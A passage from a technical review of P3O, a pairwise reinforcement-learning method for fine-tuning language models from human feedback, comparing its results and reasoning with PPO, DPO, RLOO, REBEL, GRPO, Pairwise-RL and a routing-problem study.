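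PPO's lower KL may result from its settings. Havrilla and colleagues list a target KL of 6 among their PPO hyperparameters. The penalty typically grows once the policy moves past such a target. If the Berkeley runs kept a similar target, it could have held PPO near its final KL of 7. The learning rate is the only PPO setting that Wu and colleagues describe tuning.

GPT-4 was also the only judge independent of the reward model. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but they could have used human judges. Havrilla and colleagues did so for their own models on the same two tasks, and PPO beat the supervised model in at least 60% of dialogue comparisons at every model size. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which answer was more helpful, so they didn't test harmlessness, the dataset's other purpose. P3O's answers were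 the shortest on average, so if GPT-4 favored long answers, as automated judges often do, the bias would have worked against P3O.

The models were small even for 2023, and their answers were often poor. Asked how to make soap at home, the P3O model suggested freezing the ingredients and using deodorants, the DPO model advised against trying, and the PPO model called soap making a good way to get involved in the community. GPT-4 judged the P3O answer the most helpful. Differences between answers this weak may not carry over to models that can already answer the question.

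### Which change made the difference

P3O differs from PPO in several ways at once, and the experiments change them together. Online DPO provides a partial control because it shares most of P3O's changes:

| | PPO | P3O | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two responses to a prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns a value function | Yes | No | No |
| Assigns credit to | Each token | The whole response | The whole response |
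| Unaffected by reward shifts (Theorem 2) | No | Yes | Yes |

P3O and DPO reached nearly the same reward on dialogue, well above PPO's. Any of the changes they share could be responsible, as could the greater distance both policies moved. But the table doesn't show why P3O used less KL than DPO, since the two have the same entry in every row. Wu and colleagues suggest that the update itself causes the difference. Each policy-gradient step is meant to improve the penalized reward, whereas DPO moves toward a target policy and may be less efficient along the way.

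They also observe that DPO usually reached a higher reward than PPO but controlled KL less well. Unlike PPO, DPO is unaffected by reward shifts, so this property alone isn't enough to produce a better trade-off between reward and KL.

No experiment directly tests whether reward shifts hurt PPO. The simplest test would add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt and rerun PPO; P3O's updates would stay the same. If the shifts do hurt PPO, its results should get worse as the constants grow and improve if PPO subtracts each prompt's average reward. Another useful run would keep PPO's value function but give the whole response a single advantage, which would separate the effect of removing the value function from that of dropping token-level credit.

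The PPO runs on TL;DR may not have been exposed to reward shifts at all. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on summarization with trlX, scores the human-written summary of each post and subtracts that score from the reward for the model's summary, which cancels the shift $d(x)$. Wu and colleagues don't say whether their runs included this step. If they did, P3O's advantage on TL;DR must have another cause. The normalization that Havrilla and colleagues describe would not cancel the shift, because it divides rewards by a running standard deviation and normalizes advantages over the whole batch, not prompt by prompt.

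The response lengths are weak evidence of the problem. Negative rewards bias PPO toward long responses until the value function learns the level of the rewards. Dialogue rewards averaged about −1.2 at the start, and PPO's responses stayed near their original length while P3O's became 29% shorter. But a value function should learn a level common to all prompts fairly quickly. PPO had also moved less from the starting model in general, which could explain the lengths just as well.

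## Later tests and the spread of comparative methods

Three of P3O's developers (Banghua Zhu, Tianhao Wu and Jiantao Jiao) next helped release Starling-7B, an open chat model, in November 2023. It was trained with APA, Zhu's earlier method, rather than P3O. According to the model card, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, the team started from an existing model, OpenChat 3.5, and trained a reward model on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, APA raised the score from 7.81 to 8.09. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher. GPT-4 supplied both the training rankings and the grades, which may have inflated the gain. The card gives no reason for choosing APA over P3O.

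### RLOO and REBEL against PPO

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test of P3O's main idea on language models. They tested RLOO, which has the same gradient as P3O without clipping when there are two responses per prompt. RLOO came from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, so the idea is older than P3O. Ahmadian and colleagues used the same two tasks as the Berkeley group, with models of about 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those in the dataset, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

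| | TL;DR (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The first four rows go from PPO to RLOO in steps, a comparison the P3O experiments did not include. Vanilla policy gradient keeps the learned value function but drops clipping and the probability ratio, and sets GAE's decay factor $\lambda$ to 1. These changes gained 3 to 20 points. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and replaces the value function with a running average of all rewards, which gained at most 3 more points. RLOO with two responses per prompt added another 3.5 to 9.7 points.

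The last step is the most relevant to the Berkeley argument because a second response to the same prompt can cancel reward shifts that differ between prompts, which a running average can't do. But RLOO also learned from twice as many responses per prompt, so the gain isn't due to the better baseline alone.

Ahmadian and colleagues also found that PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. In their setting, using the critic's predictions partway through a response added bias that outweighed the benefit of less noise. Removing clipping made no meaningful difference to the reward, and clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

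Their PPO baseline looks weak, though. On dialogue with Llama, its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 58.6 for RLOO with two responses. Reward shifts could have contributed, because rewards on this task were positive, which favors short answers until the critic learns how high the rewards usually are. Vanilla policy gradient, which doesn't have this bias, averaged 39.1 tokens. But a PPO run that failed for another reason could produce similar results.

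Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replaced the policy gradient with regression. REBEL also samples two responses to each prompt, and it trains the policy so that the change in their relative probability matches the gap in their rewards:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_2)}\right] - \big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\right)^2$$

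Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and $y_1$ scores one point higher than $y_2$. The loss reaches zero when the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ have grown by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. For a two-point gap, the factor is 2.72. REBEL's first gradient step on a batch points in the same direction as P3O's. After that, its updates shrink as the policy approaches the target, so it needs no clipping. A reward shift cancels in REBEL for the same reason as in P3O.

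On TL;DR, REBEL's summaries beat the human-written ones 55.1% of the time with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 70.2% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. PPO's win rates were 51.7% and 67.4%. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three training runs. REBEL also moved further from the starting model, with 11% and 7% more KL divergence than PPO, so it did not clearly improve the trade-off between quality and KL divergence that the Berkeley group cared about.

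In a more informative comparison with iterative DPO, Gao, Chang and colleagues kept their own training procedure but swapped in the DPO loss, which considers which response scored higher but not by how much. Win rates fell to 47.2% and 63.1%. Both versions compare two fresh responses and are unaffected by shifts in reward, so the size of the reward gap was evidently useful. P3O also uses the size of the gap, but it earned no more reward than online DPO in the Berkeley experiments.

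At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL had a win rate of 78.1%, compared with 77.9% for RLOO with four responses and 77.6% for PPO, but the RLOO and PPO figures came from other papers. The PPO figure is from a study by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues of how to implement PPO for this task. It is ten points higher than the PPO result Ahmadian and colleagues got with a Pythia model of the same size. The evaluations were separate, but a gap that large suggests that much of RLOO's lead on TL;DR came from a poorly performing PPO run.

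Gao, Chang and colleagues also used REBEL to train a model from Starling's base model, OpenChat 3.5, with Starling's reward model and prompts. The resulting model scored 8.06 on MT-Bench, against 7.43 for the released Starling model and 7.69 for OpenChat 3.5. In this evaluation, APA lowered the base model's score by about as much as it had raised it in the Starling team's own evaluation. Differences of a few tenths of a point on MT-Bench are weak evidence for any of these algorithms.

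### The case for well-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues asked why DPO often led academic benchmarks when PPO had been used to train ChatGPT and Claude. They suspected poor PPO implementations and found three changes that helped: normalizing advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy.

The effect was largest on programming problems. With five attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark before reinforcement learning. Basic PPO reduced that to 18.0%. Normalizing advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO reached 34.2%. On the harder CodeContest benchmark, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and iterative DPO solved 3.2%.

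On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, with the rest tied. Tuning mattered much less here. A separate reward model gave basic PPO a score of 0.706 and PPO with all three changes 0.718. Iterative DPO scored 0.678, below even basic PPO.

These results suggest that ignoring reward shifts is not enough to beat PPO, because iterative DPO ignores them and still lost. Xu, Fu and colleagues did not test P3O, RLOO or REBEL, so the results are not evidence against P3O itself. The programming rewards also had no arbitrary shifts, because they were fixed at 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

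Part of their case against DPO applies only to its offline form. Their example has three possible responses. The starting model never produces the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO can minimize its loss by giving the second response a probability of zero, even if it gives the third, which nobody has judged, a probability of 90%. P3O and RLOO score the responses that the current policy produces, so the reward model would evaluate the third response as soon as the policy produced it.

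### GRPO and tasks with checkable answers

Comparing responses to the same prompt became common through GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It is mainly used on problems where a program can check the answer and award 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. These rewards don't come from human comparisons, and a correct answer gets the same reward on every prompt, so the Berkeley group's argument about arbitrary reward levels doesn't apply. Their practical argument still applies because some prompts are harder than others, and a baseline for each prompt reduces noise without a critic.

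Several later papers describe GRPO as a comparative method. With right-or-wrong rewards, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, its objective is a contrast between the correct and incorrect responses in a group. Without clipping or length normalization, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{correct}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of correct responses in the group and each $\bar g$ is an average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. A group that is entirely right or entirely wrong has no contrast and contributes nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this to explain why group size should depend on difficulty. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a pair of responses is uninformative 82% of the time, and a group of 16 only 19% of the time.

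In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried GRPO with groups of two responses. (Yihong Wu, the lead author, is not the Wu who worked on P3O.) They argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good and bad responses, and that estimating the average reward accurately matters less. Correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt tend to have correlated gradients, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of their shared noise. With the best weighting, a correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the original variance.

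The experiment by Wu, Ma and colleagues is also indirect evidence about P3O, because with two responses and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's advantages equal P3O's reward differences. The two methods still clip differently, and this version of GRPO also divides by response length. Wu, Ma and colleagues don't cite P3O; they arrived at pairs by reducing GRPO's group size.

They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Training with groups of two responses kept 98.1% of the average performance of training with groups of 16, using one-eighth as many responses and 21% of the training time. Average accuracy was lower with pairs in 19 of 25 comparisons, though usually by less than two points, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is too generous in saying that pairs matched or exceeded groups of 16 on most benchmarks. On AIME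 2025, a hard math competition, one model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% with pairs and 56.4% with groups of 16.

Using pairs thus saved a great deal of computation with a small loss in accuracy. The result may not carry over to RLHF, because Wu, Ma and colleagues studied only right-or-wrong rewards. With a reward model's continuous scores, GRPO with two responses would treat small and large score gaps alike, and REBEL's comparison with iterative DPO suggests that this could hurt performance.

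Yao and colleagues offer another explanation of why GRPO works, besides contrast. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, they interpret it as a method that can learn from responses generated by other policies, and they reassess the roles of clipping and the probability ratio on that basis. The Kempner Institute's *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* describes another algorithm, A\*-PO, which uses neither a critic nor a group and needs only one response per prompt during online training.

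### ByteDance's pairwise version of PPO

In April 2025, Xu, Zuo and colleagues presented Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance method, in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. They share much of the Berkeley group's diagnosis, arguing that reward scores are poorly calibrated across prompts, which can destabilize training. Pairwise-RL changes the reward but keeps PPO, including its critic (the value function) and token-level advantages.

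Pairwise-RL compares each new response with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Given both, the reward model gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the new response is better. It does this for both orderings of the pair, and the reward is the average probability that the new response is better. A new response identical to the reference therefore gets a reward of exactly 0.5.

This changes the goal as well as the baseline. P3O maximizes the average score, which has no upper limit, while Pairwise-RL maximizes a probability, which can't exceed 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, moving from a tie to a two-point lead over the reference raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but moving from a three-point to a five-point lead raises it only from 0.95 to 0.99. Xu, Zuo and colleagues expect this to discourage the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes once it is well ahead.

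Pairwise-RL still depends on the kind of scoring it was meant to replace, because an ordinary reward model chooses its reference responses. The supervised model generates several responses, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the reference, which the paper calls the "ground truth". In tests on a smaller model, the overall score was 39.2 with a single random response, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. The paper attributes the decline after 30 to errors in the reward model.

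A fixed reference also brings back differences in reward level between prompts. If the reference for one prompt is poor, almost every response to that prompt gets a high reward, and the critic has to learn this. Xu, Zuo and colleagues gave the reference answer to the critic but not to the policy. A critic trained without the reference, on a separate model's scores, did worse in five of six categories, scoring 36.8 instead of 39.5 in reasoning. P3O doesn't have this problem because its second response comes from the current policy.

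On a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL raised the average score on ByteDance's internal tests from 50.9 with ordinary PPO to 52.3. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. Scores rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50.2 to 54.2 on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The cause of the overall gain is unclear because the reward model also changed. The new one matched human choices 69.5% of the time on data similar to its training data, compared with 65.8% for the old one. A better reward model could also have improved the results under ordinary PPO. The comparison lacks a control run that uses the old reward model but converts the difference between the response's score and the reference's score into a win probability.

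Xu, Zuo and colleagues argue that P3O and DPO learn less from each sample because a single reward for a whole response makes it hard to tell which tokens mattered. They didn't test this. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, dropping token-level credit along with the value function did no harm, but their dialogue responses averaged around 50 tokens. ByteDance allowed responses of up to about 2,000 tokens, and the objection is more plausible at that length.

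Their paper mentions P3O and correctly describes it as a method that works on comparative rewards. But the bibliography entry it cites is for Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, an unrelated method for safe reinforcement learning with the same acronym.

### A direct test on routing problems

In June 2026, *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* compared P3O directly with PPO and GRPO on planning short routes rather than on language tasks. In the traveling salesman problem (TSP), one route visits every point. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), vehicles with limited capacity serve the points. The table gives average route lengths for problems with 50 and 100 points; shorter is better.

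| | TSP-50 | TSP-100 | CVRP-50 | CVRP-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.81 | 8.20 | 10.98 | 16.78 |
| P3O | 5.88 | 8.41 | 11.71 | 18.47 |
| PPO | 5.90 | 8.97 | 11.81 | 19.54 |
| POMO | 5.90 | 8.48 | 11.23 | 16.91 |

In this study, PPO treats a complete route as a single action, and its critic predicts the total length from the map alone. The comparison with P3O therefore does not test token-level credit assignment and is closer to a test of a learned baseline against a second sample. Because route length is a true measure of quality, the test concerns noise in the baseline, not the calibration of a reward model.

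P3O had the lower average on all four problems, but only the result on TSP-100 is convincing. Its routes there were 6% shorter, a gap much larger than the variation between the two training runs. PPO reached its best result after 9 to 18 of 100 epochs, while P3O was still improving near the end. On CVRP-100, the runs varied so much that P3O's lead of 1.07 could be due to chance. P3O also began training with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model explore more and may have helped it.

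GRPO beat P3O in every test, by 10% on CVRP-100, but it sampled four routes per problem instead of P3O's two and also rescaled the rewards within each group. POMO, an older method that compares four routes from different starting points without rescaling rewards, did about 8% better than P3O on CVRP-100 with one-eighth as many gradient updates. This suggests comparing more than two routes helped, although POMO's varied starting points may also have contributed. Running RLOO once with two routes and once with four would show how much group size matters.
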